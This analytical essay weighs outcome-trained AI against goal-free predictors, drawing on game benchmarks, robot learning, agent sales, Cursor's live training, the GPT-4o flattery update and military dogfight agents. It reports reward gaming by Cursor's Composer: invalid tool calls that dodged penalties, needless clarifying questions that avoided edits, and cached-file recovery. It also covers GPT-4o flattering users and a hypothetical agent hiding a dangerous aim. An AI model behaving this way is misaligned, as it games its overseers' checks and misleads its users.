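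Researchers are trying other scaffolds on the public games. *Schema* (2026) has agents work out a program that describes the game, and *VISTA* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a visual way to reason about it. Scores on the public games are hard to interpret because anyone can study those games in advance. ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on all of them just by replaying human moves.

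A scaffold can also carry lessons from one session to the next. Agno, which makes software for building agents, has a version of the test that lets an agent start with notes from its own earlier runs or from another model's. Silver and Sutton's broad definition of reinforcement learning allows this kind of continual learning, in which the weights don't change.

We can't infer from ARC-AGI-3 how well this would work in a job that lasts months. The games are short and have fixed rules, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize says that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. What an employee knows about a company may be too much to fit on a page of notes or too hard to put into words, which is the case Sutton had in mind.

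The results also complicate the safety argument for scaffolds. An engineer can read the notes that a model carries forward in the Standard harness, even if the shorthand takes some effort. The Provider Adapter also preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. At maximum effort, moving from readable notes to the adapter raised Astra's score by 36 points. ARC Prize didn't separate the effects of hidden reasoning and compaction, so requiring readable memory could lower the score by much less than that. But if most of the gain came from the hidden reasoning, a developer who wants to be able to inspect all of a system's memory would have to accept much weaker performance.

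### Pokémon

Pokémon games are much longer than those in ARC-AGI-3, but they aren't unfamiliar. The internet is full of guides to them, and a language model has probably been trained on many. The games are a better test of whether a system can keep track of a long task than of whether it can discover rules.

In March 2025 Joel Zhang, an independent developer, set up Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to play Pokémon Blue on a public video stream. The model finished the game after 813 hours. Zhang had kept changing the scaffold during that run, so he then froze it and started again, and the second run took 406.5 hours. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, presents the second run as fully autonomous. Part of the improvement may be due to the model, because Zhang used a newer version the second time. But the second run benefited from the first mostly through Zhang's own experience, which he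 had built into the scaffold.

Newer models finish the early part of the game far more quickly, but still much more slowly than an expert. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) measured how many frames of game time they needed to win the first badge, an early milestone:

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Multiple of the human record |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 4.0 |
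| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 11.8 |

A fourth model, Kimi K3, got stuck near the start. This comparison is harsher than the one in ARC-AGI-3 because it uses speed-running record holders, who typically practise the same route over and over to finish a game as fast as possible. The humans in ARC-AGI-3 were ordinary people on their first attempt. The gap may therefore reflect the value of long practice, which kind D is supposed to offer, but none of the systems in this comparison was of kind D.

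The PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, had one track for speed-running and one for two-player battles. As in Go, a program can practise battles against itself in a simulator before it meets an opponent. A win in the battle track would show the value of practice under known rules, but it would be poor evidence about unfamiliar games, where the player gets no practice beforehand.

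### Why no goal-free system has been tested

The 2025 preview compared small programs of kind D with scaffolded language models, while the later results are nearly all for kind C. OpenAI credits Astra to years of work on text training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and the other leading models have also had outcome training. Such training could have taught Astra to explore, test its guesses and keep useful notes. These skills were probably in its weights, although the facts it found about each game were in its context.

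Astra reached 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. That setting changes how long the model thinks but leaves its training in place, so the result doesn't show what a plain predictor can do. A fair test would use the Provider Adapter to compare a model trained only to predict text with a copy that also had outcome training.

The nearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-1, an older test with static puzzles. ARC Prize reports that the latest base language models, meaning those that answer without extended reasoning, still did poorly on it in March 2026. This suggests that kind A would struggle with unfamiliar games too. But ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes its base models as general-purpose language models, and some of these may have had outcome training. The test also gave them no scaffold for trying an idea and correcting it.

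A system of kind B could in principle play these games if a scaffold chose each action from a predictor's forecasts. StochasticGoose worked a little like this. Its network only predicted which actions would change the picture, and the surrounding program used those predictions to explore. This shows that a system can learn from experience without training its network to win. But StochasticGoose mostly searched, and nobody has shown that a strong text predictor in such a scaffold could come near Astra's score.

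## Robots: copying demonstrations against learning from practice

A robot that makes coffee can't easily repeat a failed attempt thousands of times, as a program can in a game, and written text contains little of what it needs to know. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, trains robots in two stages. A model first learns to copy what people do, then trains on its own attempts and on human corrections. In the company's tests, the second stage more than doubled the work a robot completed per hour on two difficult tasks. However, in a later simulation study, human corrections alone gave better results, and two companies use the copying version for paid work.

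Both versions are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction, such as "make me an espresso", and output movements for the robot's arms. Developers start with a model that has already learned from images and text. People then steer the robot through the task by remote control, and training makes the model more likely to output the movement the person made at each moment.

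The copying version is close to kind B because it predicts human movements and ordinary software carries them out. The practised version is kind C because its training depends on results.

### How copying errors build up

The robot might pick up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at a slightly wrong angle. The demonstrations seldom include this mistake, so the model has few examples of what to do next and is more likely to make a second, larger mistake. Several steps later, the portafilter may not fit into the machine. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) gives this as the reason robots trained by copying often succeed but are rarely reliable.

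A robot with a 1% chance of slipping on each of a task's 100 movements will succeed about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) if any slip ruins the attempt. If it can recover from nine slips out of ten, the chance of a ruinous slip falls to 0.1% per movement, and it will succeed about 90% of the time. Training on more recordings of flawless work may make slips rarer, but it doesn't teach the robot to recover.

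A person can correct a robot by watching it work and taking over when it goes wrong, which produces examples for the situations the robot gets itself into. But the person has to step in at the right moment, and it is hard to correct a robot whose only fault is being a little slow.

### How the robot learns from practice

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's method, Recap, and the model trained with it. The robot attempts a task many times, sometimes with a person correcting it, and people record whether each attempt succeeded.

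A second, smaller network then learns to estimate how well an attempt is going. An attempt loses one point for every time step and many points if it fails. The network predicts the sum of the points still to come, which is called the value. If an attempt is certain to succeed, the value is minus the number of steps left.

Suppose the network predicts that the robot has 2,000 steps to go. The robot moves for 50 steps, and the prediction falls to 1,900. The advantage, which measures how much better the movement turned out than expected, is −50 − 1,900 + 2,000, or +50. If the robot instead fumbles the cup during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 2,100, the advantage is −150. The method can therefore mark a crooked grip as a mistake when it happens, even though the attempt fails only later.

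The training software attaches the words "Advantage: positive" to the better movements and "Advantage: negative" to the rest. Usually about 40% of the movements in the robot's own attempts get the positive label, as does every human correction. The model then learns to copy all the movements, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is in use, the software always supplies the positive label.

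Suppose, for example, that the robot grips the portafilter straight on 30% of its attempts, and that 80% of straight grips but only 20% of crooked ones get the positive label. Straight grips then make up 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, of the positively labelled grips, so a robot that is always given this label will grip straight about 63% of the time. As in Yue and colleagues' experiments on reasoning, training makes good actions more common, but it can't easily produce an action that neither the robot nor its teachers have tried.

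The team retrains the model between rounds of practice, not while the robot works, so this is not the continuous learning of kind D. The reward penalizes waiting for a person's approval like any other delay, so a developer who wanted the robot to stop and ask would have to make asking a condition of success.

### What practice added

The main measure is throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. Amin and colleagues compared the practised robot with the same model after it had copied demonstrations of the task but before it practised:

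| Task | Time limit | Practice attempts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 alone, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 alone in each of two rounds | Throughput rose by 50% |
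| Cardboard boxes | 600 seconds | 600 alone and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled, after a drop in the first round |

The practised robots succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry. One made espresso for 13 hours straight.

The version that had not practised had already learned from advantage labels in its general training, and Amin and colleagues found that this gave it a better start than copying alone. The gain from practice might therefore be larger if measured against a version trained only by copying.

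The company's two accounts of the espresso task are hard to reconcile. The paper says that failures fell by about half, while the Physical Intelligence announcement says that the success rate more than doubled. If the success rate more than doubled to over 90%, it must have started below 50%, and failures fell to less than a fifth of their earlier level.

Physical Intelligence designed and ran these tests itself, and the results are hard to check independently because robotics has few shared tests. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) criticized the tests of the company's next model for the same reason, and Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises* added that each team sets its own conditions and criteria for success.

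### What the difference is worth

The reported ratios allow a rough estimate of the cost per coffee, though the absolute numbers here are assumptions. Suppose the copying robot completes 15 drinks an hour with an 80% success rate, and the practised robot completes 30 with a 90% success rate. Each robot costs $5 an hour for hardware, repairs and electricity. One attendant, paid $30 an hour, looks after three robots, which adds $10 an hour per robot. Every failure costs $2 in wasted coffee and cleaning.

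| | Copying | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and attendant, per completed drink | $15/15 = $1.00 | $15/30 = $0.50 |
| Failures per completed drink | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 | 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 |
| Cost of failures, per completed drink | $0.50 | $0.22 |
| Total | $1.50 | $0.72 |

A person paid $30 an hour who makes 40 drinks an hour costs $0.75 per drink. On these assumptions, practice cuts the robot's cost per drink from twice a person's to slightly less than a person's. The 843 practice attempts would take about 47 hours at 200 seconds each. With an operator present throughout, they would cost about $1,600. Compared with its cost before practice, the robot would save that much over its next 2,100 drinks, or 70 hours of work. This estimate leaves out computing, engineers' pay and the time needed to reset the scene.

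The result depends heavily on the cost of failure. If each failure cost $20, the totals would be $6.00 and $2.72, and neither robot could compete with the person. For T-shirts, where throughput rose by 50%, the hourly part of the cost would fall by only a third.

### Whether the gain needs reward

Unlike demonstrations, practice gives the robot data from the situations it gets into and a judgment of which actions went well. Physical Intelligence argues that the data alone are not enough, because a robot that copied all its own attempts would learn to repeat its mistakes.

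One simple remedy is to copy only the successful attempts. *Back on Track* (2026) tested this on a model with an average success rate of 65.2%, and the rate rose to 78.2%. But someone still has to decide which attempts succeeded, and that decision is in effect a reward of 1 or 0. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) therefore treats filtered copying as a way of doing reinforcement learning. The gains may also stop early. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), the success rate rose at first and then levelled off within 400 attempts.

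Human corrections need no numerical reward, and copying them can work better than Recap. *SimPT* (2026) tested both on seven simulated tasks, where plain copying succeeded 67.3% of the time, Recap 76.5% and copying with corrections 82.1%. When the researchers used a simpler way of collecting practice data, Recap fell to 66.6%, slightly below plain copying. They suggest that the value network can overfit and produce unreliable labels when it has few attempts to learn from.

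Reward can also work without corrections, as the T-shirt task showed. In a stricter version, where the collar had to face up, the robot succeeded 97% of the time after practice. Amin and colleagues credit this to reward alone, but they report in their appendix that they also collected corrections for the test.

Other groups have had mixed results with practice. *WCM* (2026) found that Recap significantly raised throughput in folding towels, cleaning a stovetop and picking up moving sushi. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) found no consistent gain when a chess-playing robot trained on its successful attempts, on advantage labels or on about 1,000 attempts with human coaching. *RePO-VLA* (2026) compared part of Recap with a method that deliberately creates slips and records people recovering from them, and concluded that neither was clearly better. The comparison used another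 group's reproduction of Recap because the official code was not available.

The most informative comparison comes from Physical Intelligence's next model, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a single general model trained to copy a mixture of good and bad attempts. Each attempt was labelled with its length, a human quality score from 1 to 5 and notes on any mistakes. In use, the prompt specifies a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes. The model performed about as well as the separate models trained through practice did on their own tasks, and had higher throughput in varied laundry and box assembly.

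The training data included attempts that π∗0.6 had made during its reinforcement learning, so by copying them the new model picked up some of what π∗0.6 had learned from reward. When Ai and colleagues left out the data from robots working alone, the new model did worse on every task it shared with π∗0.6. It also did worse when they kept those data but removed the quality labels. These labels don't have to be rewards, but a developer who wants to keep outcome training out of a system also has to check which models produced the demonstrations.

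A scaffold can also supply some of the judgment. *Back on Track* added a monitor that detects a failing attempt and a world model that plans a way out. The combined system reached 80.9%, slightly more than filtered copying, without changing the original model's weights. The result counts against premise 3 on capability, but the scaffold searches for actions that lead to success, which is the kind of planning that worried Armstrong.

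Bengio's proposed predictor would also learn from recorded attempts, but without any reward for success.

### Copying in paid work

Better data has also made plain copying more useful. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use its copying models to serve customers. Weave, whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, reports that adding its own data to the model's general training reduced missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50%. Ultra's robots pack online orders and worked without human help for 96.4% of one full shift. Both companies have remote staff who step in when a robot gets stuck.

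These are the companies' own figures, and neither compares copying with Recap on the same job. But they show that a robot can earn money before it has learned from reward, if people handle the remaining failures. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a service that lets other companies train its models. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the usual process as collecting demonstrations, training the model, testing it, and using its failures to decide which data to collect next.

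The details of the copying method also matter a lot. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls copying on the target robot the default, and reports that an improved recipe raised one model's average score on a common set of test tasks from 76.5% to 97.1%. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026) reports that in a real-robot contest where every team had the same data budget, careful choices about which demonstrations to keep and which saved version of the model to use had large effects.

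Some developers still expect copying to reach a limit. The robot maker Humanoid claims in *KinetIQ Ascend* that a copying model cannot exceed the speed or quality of its demonstrator. This is too strong if the model has many demonstrators, because it can learn to imitate the fastest and most careful of them. Kyle Vedder, who worked on π0.7, makes a more practical objection in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, arguing that people can't keep correcting robots on every new task until the robots are reliable. He thinks the answer is reinforcement learning in simulators, but says researchers have yet to make it work well for robots.

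Developers can also limit reward to the part of a job where copying is weakest. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives the example of aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw, which is much harder than picking the screwdriver up. In its method, a small network learns by trial and error to adjust the movements that a large model suggests. *[Paper Notes] RL Token* (2026) reports that a few minutes to a few hours of practice made the hardest phase of a task up to three times as fast. A company that used reward only for a few difficult seconds of a job, and copying for the rest, would confine much of the outcome training to a small, replaceable part of the system.

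## What customers and investors pay for

Companies have barely begun to make money from robots, but sales of language models reached billions of dollars a month in 2026, and much of the growth came from agents that write code and do office work. If the market favors outcome training, we should see it in these sales. We can learn less from them about goal-free AI, because the leading products are of kind C and buyers have had no comparable goal-free product to choose.

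### Sales of software agents

AI companies usually report a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | | Company statement |
| March 2026 | over $19 billion | | Press report |
| April 2026 | over $30 billion | | Company statement |
| August 2026 | | over $40 billion | Press report |
| End of September 2026 | | close to $50 billion | OpenAI's finance chief, in an interview |
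| End of October 2026 | about $81 billion | | Regulatory filing |
| End of November 2026 | | $50 billion | Unnamed people |

Anthropic's own figures appear in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Small (2026) relays Bloomberg's March figure in *Anthropic Doubles Revenue to Nearly $20B in a Few Months*. OpenAI's August figure comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026), and its two later figures come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that a higher figure for OpenAI, about $70 billion, was revised to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting.

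Actual revenue is a more reliable measure. Anthropic reported about $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and an unnamed person put OpenAI's at $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Even these figures are not strictly comparable, because the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

Coding agents account for a large but uncertain part of these sales. The Wall Street Journal credited Anthropic's lead over OpenAI partly to its coding tool, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a second-quarter report for investors, puts sales of that tool, Claude Code, at $2.5 billion a year. This would be about 18% of Anthropic's annualized sales if the figure dates from early in the year, when they were roughly $14 billion,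 or 8% if it dates from April, when they were $30 billion. The figure probably also leaves out sales to programmers who use Claude through other companies' products. Office workers who don't write code seem to spend much less. Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, such users of its enterprise product spend under $75 a month on average.

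OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter also followed the release of agents. Its president, Greg Brockman, said annualized revenue rose by 70% and the business part doubled, according to Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026). He credited tools for programming and office work, including ChatGPT Work, an agent that uses a company's files and applications to produce documents and spreadsheets. If business customers accounted for just over half of annualized revenue at the end of the quarter, revenue from everyone else grew by about 48%. Consumers who mostly ask questions are still a large market, but one that is growing more slowly.

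### How quickly buyers move

Customers switch to new models quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models (which anyone can download) processed more than half of the text in August 2026, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Developers were apparently willing to pay well above the lowest price for some of their work.

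A weak release can also hurt revenue. OpenAI's run rate barely moved in October and November, and people familiar with the matter blamed the poor reception of its model GPT-6.2. Price also affects revenue, so these episodes don't isolate the effect of quality. OpenAI had cut its prices by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September.

In the market model, such habits would mean a high yearly rate of switching, which leaves little room for a safety cost. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' profit against the interests of the people its conduct affects, as its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. Yet it warns investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that accept no similar limits. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the filing to mean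 that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses Claude to speed up the development of later models. The warning shows that a company with a legal duty beyond profit regards the pressure as real. It doesn't show how many sales a safer product would lose, because companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus.

Buyers want working software, and would presumably accept it from a goal-free system that did the job as well for the same price. The sales are evidence of demand for AI that can act, which developers have met with outcome training. None of this shows that buyers want the system to have goals.

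### More code, but less growth in finished software

Programmers can buy a great deal of AI without releasing much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would involve about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8/1.3). Releases may have become larger, or code may be waiting for work that people still do, such as review.

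Anthropic's account of its own work has the same limitation. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026). Anthropic also says its quarterly revenue grew 86-fold between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, while its headcount grew a little more than fivefold. Revenue per employee therefore rose at most 17-fold, and much of that must reflect demand for better models and spending on computers.

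Anthropic's pricing widens the gap between sales and results. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), so Anthropic still earns money when an agent runs for an hour and produces nothing useful. Competition limits this somewhat. Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 5.5 cut its customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, which is a selling point only if buyers pay attention to finished tasks.

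Customers may stop increasing their spending on agents if the benefits continue to lag behind the amount of work the agents do. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation. That would slow the spread of agents but wouldn't necessarily help a goal-free rival. A company disappointed by an agent that writes code but rarely finishes a product has little reason to replace it with a predictor that only answers questions.

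### A completion model trained on acceptances

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has gone further than most companies in training on live use. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), the model was handling over 400 million requests a day in September 2025, each a possible source of training data.

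A wrong suggestion is distracting, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

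This form of reinforcement learning needs data from the current version of the model, because an older version would have made different suggestions. Cursor therefore releases a new version to users, collects their reactions and trains again. Each cycle took one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but programmers were interrupted less often by suggestions they didn't want. If they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70. Under the simplified reward, the model's total would rise from 5 to about 10.6.

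A scaffold can do something similar. By 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had a separate small model that scored each possible suggestion using facts such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Jain's best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. If it was below 15%, ordinary software hid the suggestion. Because this rule was separate from the model, an engineer could change the threshold without retraining anything. Jain calls this approach viable, but Cursor wanted to use the Tab model's own knowledge of the code. The published comparison is with Cursor's previous model, so it doesn't show that a filter would have done worse.

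Cursor's method also changes the kind of model being trained. A predictor trained on recorded edits is rewarded for matching what a programmer did next, whereas the new Tab model is rewarded for producing suggestions that programmers accept. A plausible line with a subtle error gets the same reward as a correct one if the programmer accepts both. Acceptance is a weaker signal than Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards because programmers usually accept a suggestion before running the code.

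### Agents trained on live use

In March 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Developers usually train such models on test problems in simulated computers. But the person giving instructions is harder to simulate than the computer, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor therefore collects billions of tokens from real sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs tests to catch any serious decline before releasing the new version. The process takes about five hours.

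In an A/B test, live training of Cursor's Composer 1.5 raised the share of its edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%. It also reduced complaints in follow-up messages by 3.13% and delays by 10.3%. These gains are modest and don't show how many customers Cursor would lose without them. But whether an edit stays in the code is closer to a real result than whether the user pressed Tab to accept a suggestion, because programmers usually remove edits that they find don't work.

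Each version's weights stay fixed while it runs, as in kind C, but within hours Cursor replaces it with a version that has learned from what it did. Cursor's system as a whole is therefore close to kind D. So far, it learns the same lessons for everyone. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would come closer to having the local knowledge that Sutton considers essential for a job.

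Live training produced two faults that resemble cheating. One involved the tools Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool request, so Composer avoided a penalty if it made one on a task it was likely to fail. Training made invalid requests more common until Cursor began to count them as failures.

Users could more easily have mistaken the other fault for caution, because Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, and it lost nothing for code it didn't write. The rate of editing fell sharply. Cursor noticed the change in its monitoring data and altered the reward.

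Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to keep cheating in live use. A model that exploits the reward in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas a real user with a job to do will be dissatisfied. They say this holds only if the reward captures what users want. Cursor's own monitoring caught the problem with the clarifying questions, so that case doesn't show customers enforcing good behaviour.

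Simulated training has produced more elaborate tricks. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* reports that a later model, Composer 2.5, recovered a deleted part of a program from a leftover cache in one exercise and took apart compiled code to reconstruct a missing interface in another. Cursor's monitoring tools also detected these. In ordinary work, though, a customer might be delighted by an agent that recovered a lost file this way.

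Frequent updates can both help and harm safety. Cursor can correct a bad reward the same day, which supports Silver and Sutton's hope that users and developers will adjust agents step by step. But several releases a day leave only hours to test each one, and a check for declining performance could miss an unwanted new behavior that performs well.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI learned how misleading approval can be after it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

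The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI explained, in a passage quoted by Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations strengthened the effect, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*.

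An example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose a user plans to put her savings into a friend's café. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on expected thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.8. If thumbs ratings count for 20% of the reward and the main signal for the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.48. If thumbs ratings count for 70%, the flattering answer wins by 0.68 to 0.59 with the same scores.

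A few expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery. Its usual evaluations showed no problem, and users responded well to the new version in trials that compared it with the old one. The company went ahead because of these results, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

Public complaints followed quickly, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it. By the next day it had restored the earlier version for all free users and expected to finish for paying users within hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

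This was training on human approval, which is not outcome training in the strict sense. OpenAI could easily withdraw the new version because it still had the old weights and controlled the servers, and nothing in the episode suggests that GPT-4o resisted correction. The episode shows that a company can unintentionally introduce a bad objective and that customers may at first prefer the result.

### When customers notice

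Customers are good at noticing faults that soon cause them trouble. A programmer who gets a useless suggestion rejects it within a second, and one whose program crashes knows whom to blame. In such cases a developer loses business for a bad objective as well as for bad performance, and so has good reason to fix both.

Flattery is harder to catch because the person it harms may enjoy it. Most users rate one answer at a time and can't see what a more candid model would have told them. GPT-4o's change was sudden and extreme, and people could compare their conversations in public. If OpenAI had made the model slightly more flattering each month, users might have come to prefer it without complaint.

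Rare harms are hard to find even in a careful trial. Suppose an update slightly improves most conversations but leads one user in 10,000 each week to do something seriously harmful. A week's trial with 20,000 people would include about two such cases, which the average improvement could easily hide. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a full release would produce about 50,000 cases a week. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports that OpenAI also acknowledged it had not focused on how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

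Sometimes the customer has no reason to object. A travel agent of kind C might reserve rooms at six hotels and cancel five at the last minute so that its user always gets the best one. The user would rate it highly, while the hotels would lose money on the empty rooms. As in premise 4, the buyer benefits and others bear the harm, so better feedback from buyers would only strengthen the habit.

Customers also see only what a system does. An agent with a dangerous long-term aim would look harmless to a buyer as long as good service helped it reach that aim. The Cursor and GPT-4o cases involve visible habits that developers could reverse within days, so they are weak evidence of whether a market would detect such a fault.

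### Investors in learning from experience

Some investors are betting that kind D will overtake the current products. David Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London, and in April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. This was Europe's largest ever seed round (a new company's first major investment), according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*.

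Silver wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that discovers knowledge for itself, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. The plan follows his essay with Sutton, including its ideas about world models and lifelong learning.

By September the company had hired six cofounders. Three of them, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat leading players of the video game StarCraft II. Kahn reports that Oh will run the company's reinforcement learning. Like most of the successes in Silver's essay, AlphaStar learned in a simulated game.

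Sutton has founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, his former student at the University of Alberta. They want agents that never stop learning, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and must change as circumstances do. They therefore consider training on synthetic data a big mistake, unlike developers who hope to generate enough practice problems in advance.

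Sutton told Patel in 2025 that new learning tends to damage what a network has already learned. He now calls the problem "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a training algorithm that he and Javed favour. Oak Lab aims to build a system with a trillion adjustable connections that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. These are the founders' own claims, made in an interview with a venture capital firm.

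It is unclear whether either company has published results or released a product. Ineffable was about five months old when it raised money, so investors were paying mainly for Silver's record and his plan. A convincing result would be an agent that improved over months in a real job and beat a frozen language model that had good notes, at a similar cost.

Far more money has gone to kind C. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026, according to its prospectus, and raised another $81 billion in its public offering. Ineffable's round is about 0.5% of that total. The comparison is unfair to a new company, but it shows that investors have not abandoned language models for systems that learn only from experience. It doesn't show what they would pay for goal-free AI, partly because LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop it, has no shares to buy.

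## Military systems: air combat agents and language models in planning

If competition removes safer systems anywhere, it should do so in the armed forces, because defeat in war is so disastrous. Armed forces use two very different sorts of AI. The agents that fly fighter aircraft learn by trial and error in simulators, not from human text. The language models that help with intelligence and planning are mostly commercial products of kind C.

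### The simulated dogfights of 2020

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether AI could learn close-range air combat. Eight teams built agents to fly a simulated F-16 fighter against a single opponent. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the practice opponents the organisers built. The simplest flew straight and level, while the best learned by self-play, in which an agent fights earlier versions of itself and meets the more skilled ones more often. When the agent wins often enough, the software adds a copy of it to the pool of opponents.

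In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) explain the scoring and the runner-up agent, which they built at Lockheed Martin. An agent did damage by keeping its opponent inside a 2-degree cone in front of its own aircraft's nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second fell linearly from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. A fight ended when one aircraft ran out of health or after 300 seconds.

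An untrained agent almost never gets an opponent into such a small cone, so it would seldom receive any reward to learn from. Pope and colleagues therefore added rewards based on expert knowledge of good flying. They trained three networks with different rewards, then a fourth that selected which of the three flew the aircraft at each moment.

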